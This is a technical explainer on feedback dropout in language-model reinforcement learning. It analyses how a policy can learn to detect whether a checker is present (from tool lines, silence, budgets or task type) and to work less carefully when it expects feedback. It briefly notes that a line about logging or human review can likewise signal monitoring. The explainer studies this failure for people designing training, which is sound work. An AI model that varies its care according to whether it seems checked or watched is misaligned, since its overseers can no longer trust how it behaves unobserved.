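# Policies that detect whether feedback is present and switch behaviour accordingly

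## Withholding feedback during training, and the policy it is meant to produce

Feedback dropout is a training method in which the developer randomly withholds the output of a checker or tool that an AI model would otherwise read while it works. Related practices include context dropout and tool dropout. Developers hope the model will make good use of a test suite or critic when it has one and still work carefully when it has none. The method can fail if the model learns to detect whether feedback is on and develops a separate way of working for each case, so that how carefully it works depends on whether a checker seems to be available.

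### Policies, verifiers and scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps the text so far to the next action. For code generation, *Beyond Binary* (2026) defines the policy's input at turn t as the sequence (x, y₁, o₁, …, yₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where x is the problem, each y is an earlier attempt and each o is the result of running that attempt. At the first turn, the input is only x.

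A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer or a step. A test suite runs code and compares the results with the expected ones, a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows, and a critic model reads a draft and comments on it. Some verifiers return more than a verdict. The one in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists every property the code fails to satisfy, with its category, its location in the source and the verifier's message. In-context feedback is any output from a verifier, critic or other tool that the policy reads while it works.

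In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's mean score from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four attempts score 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Each attempt at 1.0 therefore gets +1 and each attempt at 0.6 gets −1, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

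The score is used to update the weights, and the policy need never read it. In-context feedback affects the rest of the episode (one run at a task, from prompt to final answer) and leaves the weights unchanged. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by how long their effects last: error messages that a coding agent reads while fixing a bug improve that one episode, while a signal that changes the weights affects every later one.

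Reward and text feedback are easy to confuse because a single run of a test suite can supply both. In *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training code models, running a candidate program yields a number, such as the share of tests passed, and text, such as failing cases, stack traces and compiler errors. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its notation. A feedback provider supplies text after each attempt, and a separate reward function grades every attempt against the original prompt.

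### One coding episode, with and without test output

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy can run a few visible tests through a tool. Ten hidden tests, six on odd-length lists and four on even-length lists, determine the score.

In the episode with test output on, the policy's first draft sorts the list and returns the middle element. That works for [3, 1, 2], but for [4, 1, 3, 2] the draft returns 3, and the median is 2.5. The policy runs the visible tests and gets a message with the failing list, the expected value and the actual one. Its context now contains the task, its draft and this message. Its second attempt averages the two middle elements when the length is even, passes all ten hidden tests and scores 1.0.

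With test output off, the task and the weights are the same, and the draft may be too, but the tool call returns nothing useful or the prompt never offers the tool. If the policy submits its draft unchanged, the six odd-length tests pass and the score is 0.6. To reach 1.0, it has to catch the even-length case unaided, perhaps by working through a short example before it writes any code. The hidden tests still run at the end, so training receives the score even though the policy doesn't see the test output.

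Feedback dropout mixes episodes with feedback and episodes without it. A random variable, the mask, turns feedback off with probability p. Some methods draw the mask once per episode, and others draw it at each step. The first draft is whatever the policy produces before any feedback could have arrived, so the content of the feedback cannot have influenced it.

### Why developers withhold feedback

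The simplest reason to withhold feedback during training is that it may not be available once the model is in use. Song and colleagues point out that users mostly want a good answer on the first try, and that a human critic who commented on drafts during training will usually be absent afterwards. They make an exception for feedback such as code execution, which a deployed model can often get for itself. Withholding feedback from a coding agent with a working test runner therefore needs a different justification.

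One possible reason to withhold feedback is its cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which checking a coding agent at every step resolved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the total cost. Checking only the steps that close out a task, 4% of all steps, resolved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. The verifier scores candidate actions and does not write messages for the policy to read, but the arithmetic carries over, since an agent on the cheaper schedule takes 96% of its steps unchecked. Engineering can reduce the cost of checking. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* attributes most of its training environment's cost to verification, but keeping the verifier's processes running between calls cut the delay per call roughly tenfold.

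*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 21 models respond when a tool fails. It intercepted the first tool call and returned an error instead of the result: a timeout, a rate limit, a server fault, a refused login, malformed data or a changed interface. A model earned credit if it then retried with the correct tool. Accuracy fell by roughly 30%. The errors were temporary, so the benchmark measures recovery from a failed call more than the ability to do without the tool. Training a small model on randomly altered queries, tool lists and tool descriptions closed about 27% of the gap on runtime errors, although the training data contained no runtime errors.

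These reasons stem from a worry that a policy will come to depend on help it receives during training. *SafeBranch* (2026) describes an agent that trained with a critic's guidance in its prompt and failed to act safely without it. *SKILL0* (2026) raises the same problem for written skill guides that stay in context throughout training.

### What current methods withhold

*Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that reads images and text to answer questions using a cropping tool. Such a model can call the tool, ignore the enlarged crop and answer from the original image. To discourage this, training removes the original image with probability 0.5 after the first successful tool call. The question, the text so far and the crop remain, and the tool's response includes a notice that the original is gone. GRPO compares attempts only with others that drew the same outcome (image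 kept or removed), so that an attempt is not rated worse merely because its image was removed. After training, the original image always stays.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the model had come to rely on the crops by giving it either the correct crop or an uninformative one (a random region or a grey rectangle). They then measured what share of the errors made with uninformative crops disappeared with the correct one. The share was 53% after GRPO with a reward for correct answers only, and 69% with their method. Their method also added rewards for good cropping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the image. The method differs from feedback dropout in the strict sense because it withholds part of the task, and does so to make the model rely more on its tool.

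Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeClaw*, hide the tools themselves. Their agent forecasts and interprets time series such as share prices and temperatures, and it first goes through an exploration phase in which it compares several ways of solving each task. Agents in this phase tend to settle too early on a few familiar tools. TimeClaw therefore keeps tool i visible with probability

((1 + n_min) / (1 + n_i))^α

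where n_i counts past uses of the tool on that kind of task, n_min is the count for the least-used competing tool, and α > 0 sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, a tool with nine past uses stays visible one time in five if its least-used rival has one past use, and the rival always stays visible. Tools that a task cannot do without are exempt. The agent spread its calls over more tools as a result. But TimeClaw never changes the model's weights. It stores lessons as text and inserts them into later prompts, so it illustrates the practice of withholding without showing what withholding does to a policy in training.

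Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, come closer to true feedback dropout. They trained travel-planning agents with reinforcement learning and randomly replaced some tool results with a message that the tool was unavailable. Failure rates of up to 5% per call made little difference to a three-billion-parameter model. At 10%, training slowed and the final success rate dropped noticeably.

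The 10% failure rate applies to every tool call, and the demonstrations these agents started from averaged 9.2 calls. At that length, about six episodes in ten contain at least one failure. The test environment had no failures, so the experiment measures how withholding affects performance when tools work, not whether it helps agents cope when tools break. Much higher rates can work when other material is withheld. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), which adds hints to the prompt during training and sometimes leaves them out, got its best results with a dropout rate of 0.5.

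### Robust and gated policies

Developers hope for a robust policy, one that works with equal care whether or not it has read something that makes feedback likely, and that uses feedback when it comes. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares a similar ideal to the way people learn to use calculators and search engines but can still reason without them.

The alternative is a gated policy, which uses a presence cue to choose between two ways of working. A presence cue is anything the policy can read that is correlated with the mask. In the median task, it might be the line in the prompt that lists the test tool. A gated policy writes a quick draft when the line is there, and relies on the tests to expose any error in the even-length case, but works through an example first when the line is missing. The table shows how both policies behave in three situations, assuming that the quick draft has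 the flaw described above and the careful draft does not.

| Situation | Robust policy | Gated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool listed, test output arrives | careful draft, score 1.0 | quick draft, then a repair, score 1.0 |
| Tool not listed | careful draft, score 1.0 | careful draft, score 1.0 |
| Tool listed, call times out | careful draft, score 1.0 | quick draft with no repair, score 0.6 |

If training contains only the first two situations, the policies cannot be distinguished by their scores. The difference appears when the cue does not match whether feedback is available, such as when a tool listed in the prompt is broken.

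Even a robust policy behaves differently when feedback is present, because it can revise its code after an error message. A gap in final scores between runs with and without feedback may therefore mean only that the feedback was useful.

One real fault is preparing less carefully because feedback is coming, which shows in the first draft. Another is working poorly when feedback is absent. Some tasks are harder without a checker, so judging the second fault requires a baseline. The no-feedback deficit measures how much worse the policy performs, when tested without feedback, than a comparable policy trained without any. A policy can have either fault without the other. On this task, the gated policy in the table has no such deficit when the prompt omits the tool, but it still prepares less carefully when the prompt lists it.

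### Withholding the score instead

Developers sometimes withhold all or part of the score without changing the policy's input. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models using a judge model that graded answers against a list of criteria. At each training step they left a random share of the criteria out of the score, so that no trick for satisfying a single criterion would be rewarded every time. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same reduced list to keep the scores comparable. Dropping 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. A stronger judge that was not used in training rated the answers up to 7 points higher on one benchmark and up to 3 points higher on another than answers from models trained on the full list.

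A tight budget can also mean that some responses have no true score during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains correct answers for only some of the prompts and scores the policy on the rest against a stand-in answer derived from the policy's own responses.

With feedback dropout, the policy can detect that test output is off during the episode, if not before, because the message does not arrive. In these cases, the missing feedback is a score that is used only after the episode ends, so its absence does not change what the policy reads. The policy can adapt to missing scores only if something else reveals them, such as a header that appears only on scored episodes.

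Training also affects the two kinds of episode differently. An episode without feedback is still scored, so training rewards good work in it as usual. An unscored episode contributes nothing to the update, so the policy's behaviour in it carries over from scored episodes.

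## Why random withholding can reward two separate behaviours

Feedback dropout trains a single set of weights on two kinds of episode. If the mask turns feedback off with probability p, training pushes the policy π towards a high value of

J(π) = (1 − p) · J_on(π) + p · J_off(π)

where J_on(π) is the expected score in episodes with feedback and J_off(π) is the expected score in episodes without it. Whether the second term makes the policy careful in general depends largely on whether the policy can tell the two kinds of episode apart.

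### The objective splits when the policy can read the mask

Suppose that every prompt reveals the mask, for instance because a line listing the test tool appears only when feedback is on. A policy maps text to actions, and a prompt with that line is a different text from a prompt without it, so the policy can respond to the two in unrelated ways. Call its behaviour π_on when the line is there and π_off when it is missing. J_on depends only on π_on, and J_off depends only on π_off, so the highest achievable value is

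max J = (1 − p) · max J_on(π_on) + p · max J_off(π_off)

These are two independent problems. No term compares π_on with π_off, so a policy that drafts the same way in both cases gets no extra reward for its consistency. It can do as well as a split policy only if one way of drafting is best in both.

Under this formula, a developer also cannot change the best π_on by adjusting p. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the best π_on is whatever maximises J_on. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the policy five times as many episodes without feedback, which may improve its work in them, but it does not make careful drafting more rewarding when feedback is on. If the policy cannot read the mask before it drafts, p matters a great deal, because one draft has to serve both cases. At p = 0 the second term vanishes and nothing trains the policy to work without feedback. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026),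 in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found that models trained on text and images together, then tested on text only, did worse than text-only models in at least 26 of 27 settings.

*ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) used an objective of this form to train a gesture-recognition network on video, body-pose and audio channels, so that it would still work when some of them failed. The objective sums a separate loss for each combination of channels, which makes 2^K terms for K channels. Instead of computing every term at every step, the method dropped channels at random, so that each step trained the network on one combination. Here too, no term rewards the network for treating two combinations alike.

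### The best predictor depends on what is missing

Statisticians have studied a close relative of this problem, in which some inputs to a prediction are missing. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, consider d inputs, an outcome Y, and a mask M that records which inputs are absent. If the aim is to minimise squared error, the best possible predictor is

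E[Y | X_obs, M]

which is the average outcome given the observed inputs and the mask. Since each input may be present or absent, there are 2^d patterns, and the predictor amounts to 2^d different functions. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) writes it out as a sum with one function per pattern, in which an indicator keeps the function for the current pattern and sets the others to zero. A gated policy has the same structure.

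An invented example shows why the functions differ. Let Y = X₁ + X₂, and suppose that for any given X₁, X₂ is on average half of X₁. With both inputs present, the best prediction gives X₁ a weight of 1. With X₂ missing, the best prediction is 1.5 · X₁, because X₁ is also used to estimate X₂. The weight changes even if X₂ goes missing by chance, as feedback does under dropout. Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues (2020), in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values*, showed that even when the outcome is a linear function of the complete data, the best predictor from incomplete data is generally not linear.

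In the example, one shared function can serve every pattern if the gaps are filled in first. Filling in X₂ with half of X₁ and adding the two gives the correct 1.5 · X₁. The 2021 paper proves that this works whenever the outcome is linear in the inputs and the filled-in value is the missing input's conditional average. For curved functions, the method usually fails. One of the paper's examples is Y = X₁² + X₂², with two correlated inputs. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. When X₁ = 1, the filled-in value of X₂ is 0.5 and the shared function returns 1.25. The correct average is 2, because X₂ varies around 0.5 with a variance of 0.75, which adds 0.75 to the average of X₂².

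Le Morvan and colleagues also prove that, with almost any smooth method of filling in missing inputs, a powerful enough learner reaches the best possible accuracy given unlimited data. The proof works because completed data points with different patterns of missing inputs lie on different surfaces, so the learner can almost always work out which inputs were missing and apply the function for that pattern. A network can therefore use different functions for different patterns even without a mask marking the missing inputs.

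These theorems apply most directly to the later part of an episode, when the policy either has or has not read test output. Its behaviour should differ there, because it should use an error message when it gets one. The first draft needs a separate argument, since the policy has then read the same task description whether or not test output will follow. A draft's reward depends on whether there will be a chance to repair it, so the policy can gain from treating the two cases differently. A predictor of some fixed outcome would gain nothing from doing so if the mask is random.

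### Quick and careful drafts: an invented example

Suppose a policy can write either a quick draft or a careful one, and its net score is the share of tests passed at the end minus a penalty for the text it generates. In this invented example, the penalty is 0.02 for the quick draft and 0.12 for the careful one.

| First draft | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30 |
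| Careful | 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80 | 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60 |

With p = 0.3, the expected net scores are:

| Policy | Calculation | Expected net score |
|---|---|---|
| Gated (quick with feedback, careful without) | 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.60 | 0.796 |
| Always careful | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 | 0.740 |
| Always quick | 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.30 | 0.706 |

Dropout partly works here, because a policy limited to one kind of draft would get more reward by writing careful drafts. But the gated policy gets more reward than either single-draft policy. It beats the careful policy by 0.08 × (1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1.

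This result depends on the penalty for effort. The careful draft passes more tests in both columns, so if the score counted only tests passed, careful drafting would always be best and training would not reward a split. But with feedback on, careful drafting raises the share of tests passed by only 0.02 and adds 0.10 to the penalty. The penalty may be explicit, such as a deduction for length, or implicit, such as a token limit that cuts off long episodes. In the median-function task described earlier, both kinds of draft ended at 1.0 when test output arrived. Training favours neither in a tie like this, so the policy's initial tendencies are likely to determine which it writes.

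GRPO can give a small difference in score as much weight as a large one, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four drafts for one prompt, two quick and two careful, and each scores exactly the average for its type. With feedback, the scores are 0.88, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.80. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so GRPO assigns +1 to the quick drafts and −1 to the careful ones. Without feedback, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.15, and the careful drafts get +1. The difference of 0.08 therefore produces as strong a push per draft as the difference of 0.30. In practice, scores also vary among drafts of the same type, which raises the standard deviation and weakens this effect.

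A misleading cue also lowers the gated policy's score here. When the prompt lists a broken tool, the gated policy scores 0.30 and the careful policy scores 0.60. The gated policy loses much less when feedback arrives unannounced. In that case it has written a careful draft and scores 0.80, when it could have scored 0.88.

Average scores may hide this. Suppose the tool fails in 5% of the tasks whose prompts list it. The gated policy then averages 0.851 on those tasks, compared with 0.790 for the careful policy, and stays ahead until the failure rate reaches about 21%. The case for a robust policy therefore depends on how bad the failures are. They are worse, for example, when an outage hits many tasks at once or when nobody notices that the tests never ran. The figure of 0.30 assumes that the gated policy submits its quick draft after the call fails. It could check its work instead, but it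 has had no practice at doing so if the tool always worked in training whenever the prompt listed it.

### The mode without feedback may be undertrained

So far we have assumed that training finds the best behaviour for each mode. In a finite run, only a share p of the episodes train the mode without feedback, and the policy may also learn less from each of them.

If every attempt in a GRPO group gets the same score, subtracting the mean leaves zero for all of them and the group contributes nothing to the update. With pass-or-fail scores, a success rate of s and G attempts per group, the probability of this is

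s^G + (1 − s)^G

Bay and Yearick (2026) call these silent groups in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With eight attempts per group and a 5% success rate, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, so about 66% of groups are silent. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% are.

Suppose that the higher of those two rates applies with feedback and the lower without it, and that p = 0.3. Groups without feedback then make up 30% of all groups but only about 13% of those that contribute to learning. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes the same imbalance between tasks trained together. Even with equal weights, the task that produces informative groups more often has more influence on the model. The paper's method discards uninformative groups and keeps sampling until each task has its intended share of the remaining ones. A developer could do the same with the two modes of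 feedback dropout, though the extra sampling takes a lot of compute when most groups are uninformative.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows that the prompt can strongly affect how many groups are informative. A one-billion-parameter model answered school arithmetic problems correctly 0.08% of the time under a prompt with no worked examples. With eight attempts per group, every attempt would fail in 99.4% of groups, and a run of 6,400 groups would yield about 40 informative ones. With the same weights, a prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough to make 80% of groups informative.

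Groups with both successes and failures also differ in how much they contribute to the update. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of G attempts succeed, GRPO's update for that prompt is the contrast between the successful and failed attempts, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. The multiplier is 0.5 when four of eight attempts succeed and about 0.33 when one does. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, groups of eight produce on average 54% of the update that very large groups would. Reaching 95% takes groups of 69, compared with 11 for a prompt the model solves half the time.

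However, a group is also silent when all eight attempts succeed. If feedback raises the success rate to 95%, this happens in 66% of groups with feedback. The mode without feedback is at the greatest disadvantage when tasks are very hard without a checker and moderately hard with one. Partial credit reduces this disadvantage, since two failed attempts may pass different numbers of tests.

With a length penalty, eight failed attempts of different lengths no longer have identical scores. Only the penalty separates them, so GRPO makes the shorter failures more likely. A policy that rarely succeeds without feedback could therefore learn to put in less effort when feedback is absent, which is when it needs more. In the invented example, it would end up at 0.30 without feedback even though it could have reached 0.60, which would show up as a no-feedback deficit.

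### Forces that work against a clean split

The objective permits two unrelated behaviours, but a neural network learns both with the same weights, so an update from one kind of episode also changes the policy's behaviour in the other.

Skills learned with help can carry over to work without it. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models hints, such as an outline of the solution, on mathematics problems where all their attempts had failed. The hints raised the success rate enough to produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures. In tests without hints, the trained models scored between 1.2 and 2.0 points higher on average than models trained with ordinary GRPO. On about 4,500 problems that one model had never solved in training, training with hints also helped, while training without them brought a slight gain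 that later faded. Unlike a checker's output, a hint arrives before the attempt and contains part of the solution. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a policy that learned to solve problems with feedback would be no better at solving them without it.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect sharing. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses simplified networks in which several pathways could solve the same tasks. The pathways in effect race each other during training, and those shared among the most tasks tend to win. Neverova and colleagues derived a related effect for dropout in a one-layer network. When two input channels are correlated, randomly dropping them adds a term that aligns their weights. Both derivations use strongly simplified settings, and neither covers a language model that can vary how much effort it puts into a draft.

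Evidence from language models comes from deliberate attempts to create two modes. Hybrid-thinking models switch between long reasoning and direct answers according to a control word in the prompt. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds of answer with models trained on only one kind. On the MATH500 problem set, the mixed model's direct answers averaged 2,971 tokens and were 77% correct, while those of the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and were 53% correct. The mixed model still reasoned at length when instructed not to, and this improved its accuracy.

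A developer who wants careful work in both modes would welcome that kind of leakage. But habits can leak in either direction, so if 70% of episodes have feedback and reward quick drafts, quick drafting may spread to the other 30%. The leakage shrinks with more training data. As Wang and colleagues increased their training set from 20,000 to 140,000 examples, the direct answers became much shorter.

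Many of the same researchers then tested whether shared weights were the cause. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of the network's feed-forward layers (the blocks that process each token separately) and left the rest shared. When their four-billion-parameter model answered competition problems directly, it used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 0.35 times per answer, compared with 6.01 for a fully shared network trained on the same kind of data. Its accuracy in that mode was 45%, compared with 35% for the shared network. Sharing the feed-forward weights had evidently kept the two modes from separating and lowered accuracy in the direct mode.

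Limited capacity has the same effect, since a small network may not have room for two elaborate procedures. But a gated policy can use one set of skills and learn a simple switch for how much effort to apply. Current models already respond to such switches. In the 2025 study, an eight-billion-parameter hybrid model averaged 11,394 tokens on competition problems in its reasoning mode, with 63% accuracy, and 4,062 tokens in its direct mode, with 24% accuracy. Sharing therefore offers better protection against two separate sets of skills than against two levels of effort.

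### Classifier-free guidance: two modes by design

Image generation offers a case in which developers use dropout to create two modes in one network and depend on the difference between them. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one such network with a label for the kind of object in the picture, and replaced the label at random with a null token that stands for "no label". To generate an image, they run the network twice per step and combine the results:

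ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅)

where z is the noisy image, c is the label, ∅ is the null token and w sets the strength of the guidance. If the network predicts 0.6 for some pixel with the label and 0.5 without it, w = 3 gives 0.9. The formula exaggerates whatever the label changed, which makes the image fit the label more closely at the expense of variety. If the two predictions were identical, guidance would have no effect.

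The null token perfectly indicates whether a label is present, and the network's behaviour splits for the same reason as before. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) notes that because labels are dropped independently of the data, a network with enough capacity and successful training learns the correct unlabelled prediction for the null token and the correct labelled prediction for each label.

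Low dropout rates are enough to train the unlabelled mode. Ho and Salimans compared rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on small images and found that 0.1 and 0.2 worked about equally well, while 0.5 was consistently worse. They concluded that the unlabelled mode needs only a small part of the network's capacity. Recent systems use similar rates. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) removes the text prompt from 10% of training samples, and *UniVL* (2026) applies three kinds of dropout at 0.1 each so that users can adjust the influence of different inputs independently.

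The two modes differ but are closely related. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves that the ideal unlabelled prediction is an average of the labelled ones, weighted by how probable each label is given the noisy image. If two labels have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and lead to predictions of 0.2 and 0.6, the unlabelled prediction should be 0.3. A network that has learned to make labelled predictions already has most of what it needs to make unlabelled ones.

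Even so, the mode with fewer training examples can suffer. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined image generators adapted from a base model with dropout rates of typically 5 to 20%. Without their conditioning input, the adapted models produced visibly worse images than the base model did. The researchers then used the base model for the unconditional prediction and the adapted model for the conditional one. For a system that generates variations on a picture, this lowered the FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 8.38 to 6.68. On a much smaller dataset the swap brought no improvement, although the dropout rate was again only 10%. The researchers attribute this to the model having had enough time to fit the smaller dataset, which suggests that the amount of training in the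 rarer mode matters more than the dropout rate.

In one respect, the rarer mode is harder to train under feedback dropout than under label dropout in diffusion models. A diffusion model gets a correct target for every training image, with or without a label, but a language policy that fails every attempt without feedback may get no training signal from those attempts.

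## How a model can tell whether feedback is present

The mask changes the text the policy receives, although the policy never receives the random number behind the mask. Presence cues can appear at many points in that text. A cue in the prompt can affect the first draft, but one that appears after the first tool call can affect only later work.

### Explicit markers

The clearest cue that feedback is present is a tool description, such as the line "run_tests(file): runs the visible tests and returns any failures" in the median task. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), the prompts for agents with and without a search tool differ only in the line that describes the tool. A line about logging or human review can similarly be a cue that the model is being monitored.

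A tool description can change a model's behaviour even if the model never calls the tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered each question once with no tool and once with a related tool that couldn't help, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer with no tool listed, but when the prompt listed a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

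The effect was not universal, since GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one percentage point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. A short instruction explaining that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer raised Flash-Lite to 64.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 38.0% to 83.6%. These results show that a tool description can suppress answers. Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per condition, and they did not examine how the models were trained, so the results do not explain where the behaviour came from.

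A model's behaviour can also depend on how the tool is described. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that the model Phi-4 called a tool in 45% to 92% of episodes on graph tasks, depending on which of three descriptions it read. A policy that switches behaviour in response to one wording of the tool line may therefore respond quite differently to a paraphrase.

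Some developers, like Wu, Sun and colleagues, leave the tool in the prompt and replace its output with a placeholder, such as "[no feedback available]". The placeholder comes too late to affect a draft the policy has already written, but it shows clearly that this call returned no feedback.

### Slots, turns and length

The layout of a prompt can reveal whether feedback is present even after a developer removes every label. Suppose the template has the heading "Test results:" before each new attempt. A list of failing tests follows the heading when there is feedback; otherwise the space is blank, which is as clear a cue as a placeholder would be.

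According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its hybrid-thinking Qwen3 models to answer directly after an empty pair of thinking tags. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts these empty tags at the start of the model's response (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas, and changed only the thinking signal. Average pass rates moved by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. In the 14-billion-parameter model, thinking turned 4.8% of prompts from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail, so the average barely changed. Similar average scores with and without a cue are therefore weak evidence that a model is ignoring it.

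Turn number is another structural cue, because many training environments cut off tools at a fixed point. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) trains a search agent that gets 20 regular turns. The software then disables the tools and requests one final answer, or does so earlier if 4,096 or fewer of the 32,768 tokens of context remain. A policy that can count turns or judge the length of its context can predict this cutoff without a label.

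Length can also reveal whether feedback is masked in ordinary episodes. If each test message takes up 300 tokens, an episode with feedback is 600 tokens longer by the third attempt than one without, assuming the attempts are the same length. Models may not judge length precisely. *Context Language Models* (2026) found that models' estimates of their context length were poor for long contexts and improved when the text included token counts. However, a model may respond to length without being able to report it as a number.

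### Resource limits

Budgets produce some of the clearest cues. A prompt might include the line "Test runs remaining: 0". In *CoRT* (2025), which trains models to run code while they reason, a model that reaches its limit gets a message that begins "You have exceeded the allowed number of code executions." *ToRL* (2025) also caps the number of calls per response, but its software ignores further requests. If the cap is the same throughout training, the policy can still learn it by counting its calls, because with a cap of two, for example, a third call never returns anything.

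A model can sometimes see how much room it will have left before feedback arrives. *ContextBudget* (2026) shows a search agent how many tokens will remain after it loads the next tool result, and has it decide whether to condense earlier material first. An agent with this information can change how it works before it runs out of room for tool output.

Unlike feedback dropout, resource limits result from the policy's own actions. An agent that uses up its test runs early has none left later, so it reaches the limit mostly in long episodes, which are often the hard ones. It may learn to save its test runs for the end, or to stop trying when few remain. *Lost in Context* (2026) examines models that give up on problems they could in theory solve. Models that gave up because of a token limit overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24%, while those that attempted the problem underestimated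 by about 19%. The comparison suggests that expecting a shortage can affect behaviour before any limit applies, though it does not prove that the overestimates caused the models to give up.

### Correlation with the task

Feedback is withheld at random only if the decision to withhold it doesn't depend on the task. Often it does, because feedback depends on which verifiers exist. Programming tasks come with test suites and formal theorems come with proof checkers, but essays have neither. A model can therefore take the opening words "Write a function that" as a cue that feedback is present, even if nothing in the prompt mentions a tool.

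The training data for Qwen3 shows how selective developers can be about which tasks they verify. For their first set of reasoning problems, the developers removed queries that were hard to verify, including those with several sub-questions and requests for general text. The reinforcement learning stage that followed used 3,995 pairs of a query and a verifier. These verifiers produced scores, not messages for the policy to read. If a developer used them to give in-context feedback, the policy would receive it only on the kinds of task they cover.

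Suppose that half of all episodes are programming tasks and half are essays, and that feedback is off in 10% of the programming episodes and 90% of the essay episodes. The overall dropout rate is 50%, but a policy that has read a programming task has only a 10% chance of working without feedback. With the rewards in the earlier drafting example, a quick draft gets more reward whenever that chance is below about 21%. Training would therefore favour quick drafts on programming tasks despite the high overall dropout rate.

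Feedback can also be correlated with difficulty. In the hint experiment by Liao, Dong and colleagues, a hint in the prompt marked a problem on which every attempt had failed. *MulFeRL* (2026) adds written feedback to training to help the policy learn from failed attempts. If a policy reads feedback only after it fails, a message indicates that its last answer was wrong, and no message suggests that it was right. Some change in behaviour is then justified, because hard problems warrant more work. This makes it difficult to tell whether a policy is responding to the difficulty or to the presence of help.

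### What silence reveals

Even with no markers and a truly random mask, the policy can learn something from the fact that no message has arrived. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that feedback is off for the whole episode, and let s be the probability that a working channel stays silent at any one step, independently of the other steps. A working channel might be silent because a linter (a program that checks code for likely errors) found nothing to report, or because a critic comments only on some steps. After n silent steps in a row,

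P(off | n silent steps) = p / (p + (1 − p) · sⁿ)

With p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, one silent step raises the probability that feedback is absent from 0.30 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46. It reaches 0.77 after three silent steps and 0.93 after five. The more often a working channel responds, the fewer silent steps are needed. If a working tool always answers, s is 0 and a single unanswered call raises the probability to 1. If a working channel is silent at 90% of steps (s = 0.9), it takes about 33 silent steps to reach 0.93.

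A single feedback message is stronger evidence than any run of silence. If the developer fixes the mask for the whole episode, one message proves that feedback is on and will stay on. A policy can therefore test for feedback before writing any code. For example, it could run the test tool on an empty file and choose how carefully to draft based on whether anything comes back.

Redrawing the mask at each step prevents this kind of inference. Silence at one step is still evidence that feedback was off at that step, but it doesn't help predict whether feedback will be on at the next. The table compares the two designs for p = 0.3 and s = 0.5.

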